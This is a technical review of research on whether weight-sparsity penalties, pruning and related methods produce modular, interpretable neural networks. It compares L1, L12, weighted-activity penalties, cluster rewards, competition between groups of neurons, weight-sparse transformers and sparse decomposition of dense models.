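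The penalty was absent at first and rose to full strength between 20% and 30% of the way through training. Soligo and colleagues also moved neurons to shorten the connections between them, as in BIMT. They then removed all weights below 1% of the largest in their layer and trained the rest without a penalty. As the penalty became stronger, the networks divided into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. By the time modules appeared, the networks had lost between 89% and 96.5% of their parameters, and the success rate had fallen by 11.4% with obstacles in two dimensions, 12.5% in three dimensions and 0.8% with keys.

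To check what the modules did, Soligo and colleagues disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50. Disabling one module in a three-dimensional network reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network trained on the key task, disabling another module reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the separation was less even. Disabling one module reduced moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced moves along its own axis by only 42%.

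Soligo and colleagues also tested which parts of the method were necessary by training networks with and without length weighting, and with and without moving neurons. They adjusted the penalty strengths so that the networks had comparable success rates. One measure was isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it, which is calculated without using the neurons' positions. Length weighting and moving neurons both increased isolation, but the benefit shrank as the penalty became stronger. They suggest that a strong enough sparsity penalty creates isolated pathways wherever the neurons are.

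Length weighting had a more lasting effect on whether the modules matched the network's function. It made groups based on connections more similar to groups based on correlated activity, especially under strong penalties, while moving neurons did not. But length weighting alone made the networks less sparse at a given success rate, contrary to the pruning curves for BIMT. Moving neurons made up for the lost sparsity. The networks without length weighting used the log penalty instead of L1. In a separate comparison, L1 gave less isolated modules than the log penalty at the same success rate, and its modules matched the network's activity less well.

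## Modules in connectivity and function

A penalty can also encourage modules without giving neurons positions. Experiments of this kind seem to give conflicting results for L1. In one, L1 produced a sparse network that apparently had no modules, and in another it made many weights specialise in a single task.

### Modules from noise

Biological neurons fire irregularly, and the irregularity grows with their activity. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete imitated this by adding noise to each artificial neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, all neurons are equally noisy. With α = 1, the noise resembles the Poisson noise of biological neurons, and with α = 2, its standard deviation is proportional to |h|.

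Training reduces the harm that noise does to the predictions, so adding noise acts like a penalty. If a neuron's output passes through a weight w, its noise adds an error proportional to w²|h|^α. For α = 0 this is w², an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. For Poisson noise, Qian and colleagues worked out the penalty for a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on examples in which only one input is nonzero. They call it L12:

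L12 = Σ (sum of squared outgoing weights) × (sum of absolute incoming weights),

where Σ runs over the hidden neurons. A neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −1 and one outgoing weight of 0.5 adds 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

Qian and colleagues tested L12 on the identity task, in which a network with four inputs, 32 linear hidden neurons and four outputs has to copy each input to the matching output. L12 divided the hidden neurons into four groups, one for each input, and kept all of them in use. L2 produced dense, mixed wiring, while L1 produced sparse wiring that they describe as non-modular.

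The table below compares four networks that all solve this task exactly. A "mixed" neuron has incoming weights of equal size but different signs from all four inputs, and the outputs recombine the mixtures. For L1 and L2, each neuron is scaled to minimise the penalty. For L12, the squares of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 1.

| Hidden neurons in use | Connections | L1 | L2 | L12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
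| One for each input | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Eight for each input | 64 | 22.6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Four mixed | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Thirty-two mixed | 256 | 45.3 | 8 | 1 |

For a given number of neurons, L1 and L12 both favour separate neurons over mixed ones, and L2 favours neither. L1 and L12 differ in how many neurons they favour. L12 is lowest when all 32 are in use, because eight neurons that carry the same signal average out one another's noise. L1 is lowest with a single neuron for each input. (L12 also has a loophole: doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones halves the penalty, so the weights can keep growing for as long as training lasts.)

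### Was the L1 network really non-modular?

According to this calculation, the best L1 network consists of four chains, each running from an input through one hidden neuron to an output. The chains are not connected to each other, so each is a module with one hidden neuron. But the matrix of incoming weights would have only four nonzero entries out of 128, without the solid blocks that L12 produces.

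Qian and colleagues judged the networks by this matrix, so they may have called the L1 network non-modular because its modules were so small. Alternatively, training may have got stuck in a worse solution, in which some neurons still mixed several inputs. Counting how many inputs each surviving neuron receives would distinguish these explanations.

They also tried L1 on a harder task, using networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and a variant of ReLU. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input. To count the modules in a layer, they scaled each neuron's incoming weights to the same length, measured the similarity between every pair of neurons, and computed eigenvalues from those similarities. Each separate group of neurons gives an eigenvalue of 0, so a large gap after the fourth eigenvalue indicates four modules. For example, if a separate group of eight neurons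 reads each of the four inputs, four eigenvalues are 0 and the other 28 are 1.

With L1, the network became so sparse that the eigenvalues were unstable, so this test doesn't show whether the network was modular. The scaling step probably caused the instability. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero can't be scaled, and after scaling, one with leftover weights of 0.001 and 0.0005 counts as much as one with weights of 1 and 0.5.

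Suppose four neurons read one input each, and the other 28 have tiny random weights on all four inputs. The eigenvalues are then 0, three values of about 0.8, and 28 values of 1. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the method would find one module, although the four neurons the network uses form four separate modules. Removing the 28 unused neurons first leaves four eigenvalues of 0, which correctly indicates four modules.

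### A penalty that spares idle neurons

For deeper networks, Qian and colleagues use a weighted-activity penalty:

L_WA = Σ w²h².

The sum runs over all connections, where w is the connection's weight and h is the activation of the neuron it comes from. A neuron with an activation of 2 and one outgoing weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the penalty. If that weight were 0.05, the neuron would add 0.01.

An idle neuron, whose outgoing weights are close to zero, can therefore stay active with almost no penalty, and training can still bring it into use. Penalising h² alone also produced modules, but it left some neurons permanently inactive, as L12 did in the deeper networks. L1 penalises idle neurons more heavily, because it pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones.

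The weighted-activity penalty divided the deeper networks into four modules, but L2 regularisation did not. The modules were less distinct when the neurons used tanh or another function that flattens for large inputs. Dropout also produced modules when it switched off each neuron 5% of the time. Qian and colleagues explain that the variance of the noise from dropout grows with the square of the activation, as it does for α = 2. This may be why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made their image classifiers more clustered.

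The penalty also produced modules on tasks that were not completely separable. When two of the four inputs had to be combined before the nonlinear functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When they were combined after the functions, the network kept four modules until the last layer. A researcher could therefore see from the wiring where the network combined the two signals.

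Finding modules took a lot of data, however. The number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of modules in the task. To learn that y₁ does not depend on x₂, a flexible network needs examples close enough together to show that changing x₂ has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that this takes about

βD · m^D

examples, where D is the number of inputs, m is the number of small intervals into which each input's range has to be divided, and β allows for error in the estimates. With β = 2 and m = 3, two inputs need 36 examples, four need 648 and eight need about 105,000.

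They measured this growth only for the weighted-activity penalty, so the figures for L1 are unknown. Ng's proof that L1 copes well with many irrelevant inputs covers linear classifiers, in which a single weight describes an input's effect everywhere, so it gives no reason to expect better results from L1 here.

### Five rules in one network

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that L1 can separate functions. Their networks receive two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), keeping the last seven bits of each result. Each network has 14 inputs, three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons and 35 outputs, seven for each result. Its 194,700 weights are not divided between the calculations in advance. They trained 30 networks at each setting.

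The paper's penalty adds up the average absolute weight of each matrix rather than the absolute values of all the weights, so a strength of 5 corresponds to a λ of about 0.00001 for each weight in the two largest matrices.

To find the weights that matter for a rule, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much the rule's seven outputs changed. In each matrix, they selected the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was practically zero. They then switched off all the other weights and tested whether the network could still apply the rule. The selected weights preserved the rule almost completely with a penalty of strength 5, but only partly without a penalty.

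They also measured how specialised each weight was. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's total effect that fall on the five rules, its specialisation is

(p₁² + … + p₅² − 0.2) / 0.8.

A weight's score is 1 if it affects only one rule, 0.375 if it affects two rules equally and 0 if it affects all five equally. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with larger effects counting for more.

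In the deepest block, the weights between the second and third hidden layers, the median score at the end of training was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 5. Doubling the strength to 10 did not raise the score further. At strength 5, the score rose gradually from 0.52 a fifth of the way through training to 0.88 at the end. The weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer remained largely shared between rules at every strength.

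One would expect L1 to produce the shared first layer, since all five rules read the same 14 bits and computing an intermediate result once needs less total weight than computing it several times. Shi and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that features are more separable in the later layers.

At strength 5, L1 and L0.5 produced smaller sets of weights than L2, which performed their own rules better and were more specialised in the deeper layers. Comparing all three at the same strength isn't quite fair, because the penalties measure size differently. For a weight of 0.01, the L1 penalty is 0.01, the L0.5 penalty is 0.1 and the L2 penalty is 0.0001. A stronger L2 penalty might have done better, although it would still have left few weights at zero.

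### How much the separate outputs explain

Each rule has its own seven outputs, which makes some of these results easier to obtain. When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights for one rule, performance on the other rules fell, as it would in any network. A weight leading to another rule's output has no effect on the chosen rule, so the selection always leaves it out. The other rules' outputs then receive no signal and never change, so only performance on the chosen rule is informative.

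Sparse output weights also raise the specialisation score in the layer before them. If a neuron in the last hidden layer feeds only one output, all its incoming weights score 1, whatever the neuron computes. If it feeds two outputs equally, chosen at random from the 35, they score 0.49 on average. A score of 0.88 is well above 0.49, but L1 may leave many neurons feeding only one output. Shuffling the output weights of each trained network and recalculating the score would show how much of the specialisation is due to sparsity alone.

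The first layer is further from the outputs, so this effect should be weaker there. That may be another reason the first layer appeared so much less specialised than the deepest block.

Shi and colleagues also combined the extracted parts, passing the output of the addition weights to the multiplication weights to calculate a(a + b) without further training. At penalty strengths 5 and 10, the result was at least as accurate as the full network's own calculation. This confirms that the extracted weights perform addition and multiplication, but it doesn't require a modular network. A dense network that can add and multiply could be run twice in the same way, and the method also worked on networks trained without a penalty, though the extracted sets of weights were much larger.

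The results were similar for logical rules, for rules applied to pictures of digits, and in a small transformer. But in every case the researchers knew the tasks in advance. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether their method would find comparable parts in a network whose tasks are implicit, such as a language model.

### Rewarding clusters directly

Instead of hoping that a sparsity penalty will produce modules, researchers can reward modules themselves. Golechha and colleagues do this by minimising

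training loss − λC,

where C is the share of the squared weight that lies inside preassigned groups. These are arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons, usually four. This reward depends on where a weight leads, which L1 ignores, but it does not depend on how many weights are zero.

The reward is very effective at raising C. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the extra training raised C with four groups from 0.24, about what chance would give, to 0.97. But C uses squared weights, so small weights barely affect it. With four equal groups, there are three times as many possible connections between groups as inside them. If C is 0.97, the connections between groups are typically about a tenth as strong as those inside. Together they still account for roughly a quarter of the total absolute weight, so a lot of information can pass between the groups.

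This may help explain why the groups didn't become more specialised by task than groups in ordinary networks. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the groups in the ordinary network also specialised in particular categories. In a language model trained on chemistry questions, hardly any groups specialised, with or without the reward, and the model trained with the reward performed worse.

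The reward did make circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues found the circuit for each CIFAR-10 category by repeatedly removing connections that the category did not need. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. They attribute this to a reorganisation of the circuits, because connections between groups make up only 0.4% of the network's parameters. (For a layer with 64 neurons on each side and four equal groups, the figure should be 1.1%, but the argument is the same.)

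A simpler explanation is that these few connections determine whether many others are needed. Each of the 64 neurons that feed the clustered layer has 4,096 incoming weights, and together these weights make up 97% of the network. If a category uses only one group, the incoming weights of the 48 neurons in the other groups can be removed. Cutting a few well-chosen connections can therefore shrink a circuit far more than cutting the same number at random, as long as each category depends on only some of the groups.

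### Groups that compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argue that the cluster reward reduces accuracy and fails to give modules meaningful roles. They instead make groups of neurons in a layer compete, so that for each image all but the most active group output zero. One added loss term encourages a clear winner for each image, and another encourages the groups to win equally often. The method makes activity sparse without penalising the weights.

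The paper's own results only partly support the criticism. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, accuracy was 58.8% with ordinary training, 57.7% with the cluster reward and 57.8% with competition. On CIFAR-100, both methods were slightly more accurate than ordinary training, though well within the variation between runs. The cluster reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, nearly the same drop as with competition.

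The evidence about roles is also mixed. Rossigneux and Haroun measure how much can be learned about an image's category from which group is most active. The score on ImageNet-100 was 0.04 with ordinary training, 0.05 with the cluster reward and 0.65 with competition, out of a possible 1.39 for four groups. But competition has an advantage on this measure because it trains the network to make one group clearly the most active, and to vary which group that is. The measure also misses any information in the pattern of activity within a group.

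A fairer test assigns each category to the group that is most often the most active for it, then removes one group at a time. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the categories assigned to the removed group and for all other categories. The last column gives the effective number of groups with categories assigned to them, which would be 4 if all four groups had equal shares of the categories.

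| Layer and training | Assigned categories | Other categories | Groups with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 3.4 |
| Second layer, cluster reward | 37.4 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| Third layer, cluster reward | 24.5 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 4.0 |

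In the second layer, the difference between assigned and other categories is 22 points with the cluster reward, twice the difference with ordinary training or competition. In the third layer, it is 14 points with the cluster reward and 18 with competition. So the cluster reward gave some groups distinct roles, but it divided the categories among them very unevenly.

In another version of the experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the added loss terms but left all the groups switched on during training. The most active group still depended on the image's category, but it could not classify images reliably by itself. Groups learned to work alone only when training required them to. Competition worked better in later layers. In single runs, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first fully connected layer and raised it by 0.3 points in the third. As in the five-rule networks, the earlier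 layer seems to do work that many categories share.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

Béna and Goodman built modules into the wiring and then asked what else was needed for specialisation. Their two digit-reading groups specialised only weakly, even with few connections between them. Three tests gave this result: they removed a group, tested how well another network could read each digit from a group's activity, and checked how a group's activity changed when one digit stayed fixed.

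Specialisation also depended on the data. When the two digits were often the same, each group's own digit was a good guide to the other, and specialisation largely disappeared. Specialisation was stronger when the two groups received letters from different parts of the alphabet, because learning to recognise one set helped less with the other.

Limited resources made specialisation stronger. Specialisation depended most on the number of connections between the groups when each group received only its own digit, and on the number of neurons in each group when both received both digits. A group with enough neurons to recognise both digits tended to do so, and the groups specialised only when they were too small to recognise both.

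Specialisation could also change while a network was processing a single pair of images. The groups were specialised at first, but if they had many connections between them, they became less specialised as soon as they began to communicate. A test at the end of processing could therefore miss earlier specialisation.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) reports a related result for recurrent networks with two groups of neurons. The networks were trained to remember two independent signals. Each group could have stored one signal, but neurons responded to a mixture of both unless training also minimised the mutual information between the groups, a measure of how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. With this added term, the groups separated first in function and only later in their connections. The paper suggests encouraging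 separate functions first and then adding a sparsity penalty.

### Why L1 gives different results

L1 limits resources somewhat differently from the way Béna and Goodman did. They fixed the number of connections between the groups, and nothing discouraged the network from using them to send far more than the one bit it needed. Under L1, each of these connections would have to improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty on its weight. L1 might therefore lead to more specialisation than a fixed limit, at least when the extra information is of little use.

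L1 penalises connections inside a group as much as any others, so it can't create the dense blocks that L12 produces. In the identity task, it favours the smallest possible modules, which are ideal for tracing each output back to its input but very hard to detect with a method that looks for groups of similar neurons. In the five-rule task, L1 favours dividing the later layers because the outputs are separate, but keeping the first layer undivided because the inputs are shared. In the digit classifiers that Filan and colleagues trained with L1, all ten outputs depended on the same pixels and many of the same strokes, so dividing the network would have meant computing the same features several times.

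If this explanation is right, L1 should separate functions less well when the rules share their outputs. Researchers could test this by giving the five-rule network a single set of seven outputs and an extra input indicating which rule to apply. The last hidden layer would then feed the same outputs for every rule, so sparse output weights could no longer make that layer look specialised. Any remaining specialisation would be stronger evidence that L1 had separated the calculations themselves.

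## Do sparse weights make a network easier to understand?

A network with few connections, even one that divides into separate parts, can still be hard to explain. Researchers test whether sparse weights help by looking for small circuits, neurons that each have one meaning, and explanations that correctly predict what the network will do on new inputs. A network can have one of these without the others. For example, nobody may be able to describe in words what a circuit of ten neurons does, and a clear description of a circuit may be wrong. Most of the experiments make networks sparse by pruning them or fixing the number of weights, so they are only indirect evidence about L1.

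### Pruned image networks

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether removing unnecessary weights exposes a simpler function, obscures the network's concepts by forcing it to pack them together, or makes no difference. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in rounds. In each round, they removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained them.

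To count the interpretable neurons, they compared the part of an image where a neuron was most active with the parts labelled as showing a concept, such as a colour, an object or a kind of scene. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counts as interpretable if it scores above 0.05 for at least one concept. For example, if each region covers 100 pixels and they share 10, the score is 10/190, or 0.053, just above the threshold.

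In one pruning study, the number of interpretable neurons among the 2,048 in the last group of layers stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the network's weights remained. It then fell gradually, along with accuracy. After ten rounds of pruning, which removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the neurons that had been interpretable at the start still were, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept as before. Pruning therefore did little harm to interpretability but didn't improve it.

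This test would miss some improvements. A polysemantic neuron can pass it because of just one of its concepts, so losing the others would not change the count. The networks were also only moderately sparse. With 16.8% of the weights left, a neuron with 2,048 inputs keeps about 340 of them on average, which is far too many to read.

A more recent comparison of pruned and dense image models also found little benefit. Circuits in the sparse models had about 2.5 times fewer connections, but they used a similar or larger share of the neurons, and the neurons were not consistently more selective.

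The location of the remaining connections can matter more than their number. In an experiment described on an online forum, researchers pruned a small handwritten-digit classifier from 26,432 weights to 539. It still classified 90.5% of the digits correctly, but a diagram of its calculations had 1,173 lines and was hard to follow. They then left the first layer unpruned and pruned the later layers more heavily. This network kept 95% of its weights but was much easier to read, because each first-layer neuron's weights can be shown as a picture of the pixels it responds to, so the diagram only had to show the few connections in the later layers.

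### Training with a fixed number of weights

Gao and colleagues made their networks far sparser by limiting the number of weights during training. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, consist of ordinary neurons and process each token separately.

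After each update by the AdamW optimiser, the program sets all but the largest weights to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The network starts out dense, and this fraction falls during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. To stop neurons from dying, the program avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights. It also limits the activations in a similar way at several points in each layer.

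Unlike L1, fixing the number of nonzero weights doesn't shrink the ones that survive, although AdamW's weight decay still shrinks them a little. It also gives exact zeros without a cutoff, and the researcher knows in advance how many weights will remain. With L1, finding a λ that leaves the desired number takes trial and error.

A fixed count is also less flexible than an L1 penalty. If the best values of four weights in a matrix are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.3 keeps all four, but a limit of two weights removes 0.8 and 0.7, even if the task depends on them. Rescaling causes problems for a fixed count too, because rescaling a single neuron can change the ranking of the weights, although multiplying all of a matrix's weights by the same number does not.

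Gao and colleagues did not try L1, so their experiments don't show whether a fixed count is better than L1 in practice. The only other sparsity method they tested was the random gates that Louizos and colleagues developed for L0. In a simple language task, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than the fixed count at every level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues had to limit the gates' penalty, because the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. This comparison measured the loss, not how easy the networks were to understand.

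### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, and another requires choosing whether to close a list with one bracket or two. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch and trained the switches to leave as few nodes on as possible while keeping the loss on the task low. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation. The usual target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

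One study compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well. At the same loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's.

Part of this difference comes from counting connections instead of neurons. If a circuit in a dense model has ten nodes in one layer and ten in the next, all 100 connections between them count. In a sparse model, most of those 100 weights are zero, so a circuit can be much smaller by this measure without using fewer neurons, as in the image models.

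In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of connections, using models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of sparse models is therefore not just a result of counting connections, but it varies with the task.

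The quote-closing circuit shows how much a researcher can learn from a small circuit. In the first MLP layer, a "detector" neuron is active for either kind of opening quotation mark, and a "type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention layers compute a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, and copy information, called the value, from the tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, a later attention layer takes its key from the detector neuron and its value from the type neuron, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a researcher to check every one, and the circuit uses nine of them.

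Other circuits are more complicated. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and working out each one by hand took about a day.

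### Do the circuits match the network?

Searching for the smallest circuit can produce one that the network doesn't use. Drori demonstrated this with a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this rule, but the search found a circuit that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the circuit that chooses between "he" and "she". Switching off thousands of nodes changes the network so much that the search can build a new function out of the parts that remain.

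Even on sensible tasks, some nodes behaved differently in the circuit than in the whole model. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names, though it was positive for male names in the whole model. In another, an attention layer that normally attends back to the name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens.

Drori also tested whether the circuits handled new sentences as the whole model did. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right pronoun is "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the whole model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of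 the 77 circuits that passed the original test gave it a probability close to zero.

Drori attributes these failures to the search rather than to sparse training. The search set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. One comment on the post suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on a particular set of them being off. Until someone repeats the comparison with a more reliable search, smaller circuits are weak evidence that a sparse model is easier to understand.

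Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit's nodes ruins the whole network's performance on the task. This is some evidence that their circuits are real, but it doesn't show that the nodes play the same role in the whole network as in the isolated circuit. They acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on some other input instead of its average value.

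Their best evidence comes from using the bracket circuit to predict the model's mistakes. An attention layer in this circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later layer checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each open bracket contributes 1, two of them among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It should also close a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains an unmatched open bracket.

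The full network, with no nodes switched off, made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so that prediction from the sparse model held for ordinary models too. Predicting errors before observing them is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. But this evidence concerns only one of the three circuits the researchers studied closely, and they did not look for the same mechanism in a dense model.

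### Neurons and weights with one meaning

Small circuits can still be hard to explain if their neurons are polysemantic. In the quote-closing circuit, only some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. Making the weights sparser also made activity in the residual stream sparser, which Gao and colleagues associate with clearer features.

Another test by Gao and colleagues gave the opposite result. A node is easier to explain if only two states matter, such as "inside a string" and "outside a string", and not how active it is. The researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much performance dropped. The results were noisy, but the drop was generally smaller in models with more nonzero weights. So although having fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits, it generally made their nodes harder to treat as having only two states.

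*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a test of individual weights instead of neurons. For each weight, a program removes it and finds the places in a large body of text where the predictions change most. A language model then proposes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit". To pass the test, a rule must apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the effect of removing it, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply must undo at most 25%. A random rule that applies to half the text would fail because it would undo about 50% of the effect either way.

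A July 2026 version of the study applied the test to two sparse and two dense models, and counted a rule only if it also worked on new text. In the sparse models, between 12% and 31% of the nonzero weights had a single short description that passed. In the dense models, a few per cent passed on one new sample, but almost none passed reliably across ten. One dense model had the same architecture and training text as one sparse model, so neither architecture nor training text explains the difference. The test uses the whole network, so it avoids the problems with searching for circuits.

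These percentages depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching to a different one changed the percentages by up to 30 points, although the sparse models always did better. The rules refer only to a few neighbouring tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role would count as unexplained. They also describe when a weight matters, not what it does. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no description that passed.

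Describing each weight can also show that a neuron's label is too simple. One neuron in a sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its incoming weights respond to these verbs, but others suppress it after verbs such as "thought", and several respond to commas and full stops.

A dense model spreads its work over many more weights than a sparse one, so removing a single weight usually has a tiny effect, which random variation can hide. The comparison between them therefore shows that individual weights are a poor unit for explaining dense models, but it doesn't rule out a simple explanation in terms of larger units. Researchers who prefer to decompose dense models after training are looking for such an explanation.

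### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running their sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Modern processors multiply matrices in dense blocks, so they can skip almost none of the work when the zeros are scattered among other weights. Many neurons also stop activating during training and go unused. Better software could reduce the extra computation, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

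Interpretable sparse models are also hard to scale. "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" reports that making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its code predictions and made its circuits smaller. But the models in the paper could not be scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while staying interpretable. More complex behaviour would also have much larger circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand.

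In a summary of the work, Gao and colleagues write that it will probably never be possible to train the most capable models this way. Their main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They hope that understanding even one such model completely would help explain intelligence in general.

### Making a dense model sparse after training

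The alternative is to train a dense model as usual and then look for a simpler description of it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) replaces each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs.

Two sparse matrices can have a completely dense product. For example, there is a 16 × 16 matrix with 256 nonzero entries that is exactly the product of two matrices with 64 nonzero entries each. A dense matrix can therefore have a simpler structure than its weights suggest. The matrices in a trained model usually have no exact sparse factors, so the method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

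‖hW − hAB‖²

for a fixed total number of nonzero entries, where h is the list of activations that the matrix receives. This keeps the errors small for the inputs that the model actually encounters.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, and compared the result with a sparse model they trained from scratch. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights in these layers.

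| Model | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Decomposed, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

Fine-tuning adjusted only the nonzero entries, so the set of connections stayed the same. The decomposed model reached the same loss as the sparse one with less than 1% of the text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparse model had almost no effect or improved its performance, while removing the decomposed model's circuits hurt performance on all four tasks.

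Yan and colleagues did not test sparse training at its best. They did not limit the activations, and their layers had about a third as many nonzero weights as the original layers, whereas only one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models by Gao and colleagues. A matrix with a third of its weights nonzero is hardly sparse enough to read, so the poor circuits are not surprising. The comparison does show that, at this level of sparsity, decomposing an existing model takes far fewer resources than sparse training.

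To test whether the sparse connections made a difference, Yan and colleagues also wrote one of GPT-2's matrices as an exact product of two dense ones. The circuits from these dense factors needed more connections than those from sparse factors. Counting connections favours the sparse version, as it did in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, because each dense unit is connected to almost everything.

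The decomposition is not unique, a drawback that sparse training avoids. Different starting points, texts or numbers of nonzero entries can produce different units, and none is guaranteed to be one the model uses. The decomposed model also only approximates the original. Yan and colleagues describe their circuits as explanations of particular tasks, not of the whole model. They have tried the method on a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

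Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using the neurons in its MLP layers as using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few features. If so, it may not be necessary to replace the neurons with such features, and a model may have small circuits without any penalty on its weights.

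### Weights that do no useful work

Even with interpretable features, a dense model's weights can be hard to understand. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with more interpretable features, using a network trained with an L1 penalty on its activations rather than its weights. They then calculated the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the others and on the predictions. There are about 331 million of these effects, which are called virtual weights.

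Many virtual weights are side effects of compression. Information passes through a residual stream with only 256 channels, so changing one connection also changes others. For example, the model's largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" is to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse, but other connections usually outweigh it, so training does little to remove it. Turner, Wu and Batson call such connections interference weights.

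A large weight is not always an important one. Turner, Wu and Batson measured importance by estimating how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest virtual weights instead raised the loss much more. Reading a dense model through its largest connections can therefore mislead. The result doesn't apply directly to pruning, because virtual weights are combinations of the weights that training adjusts.

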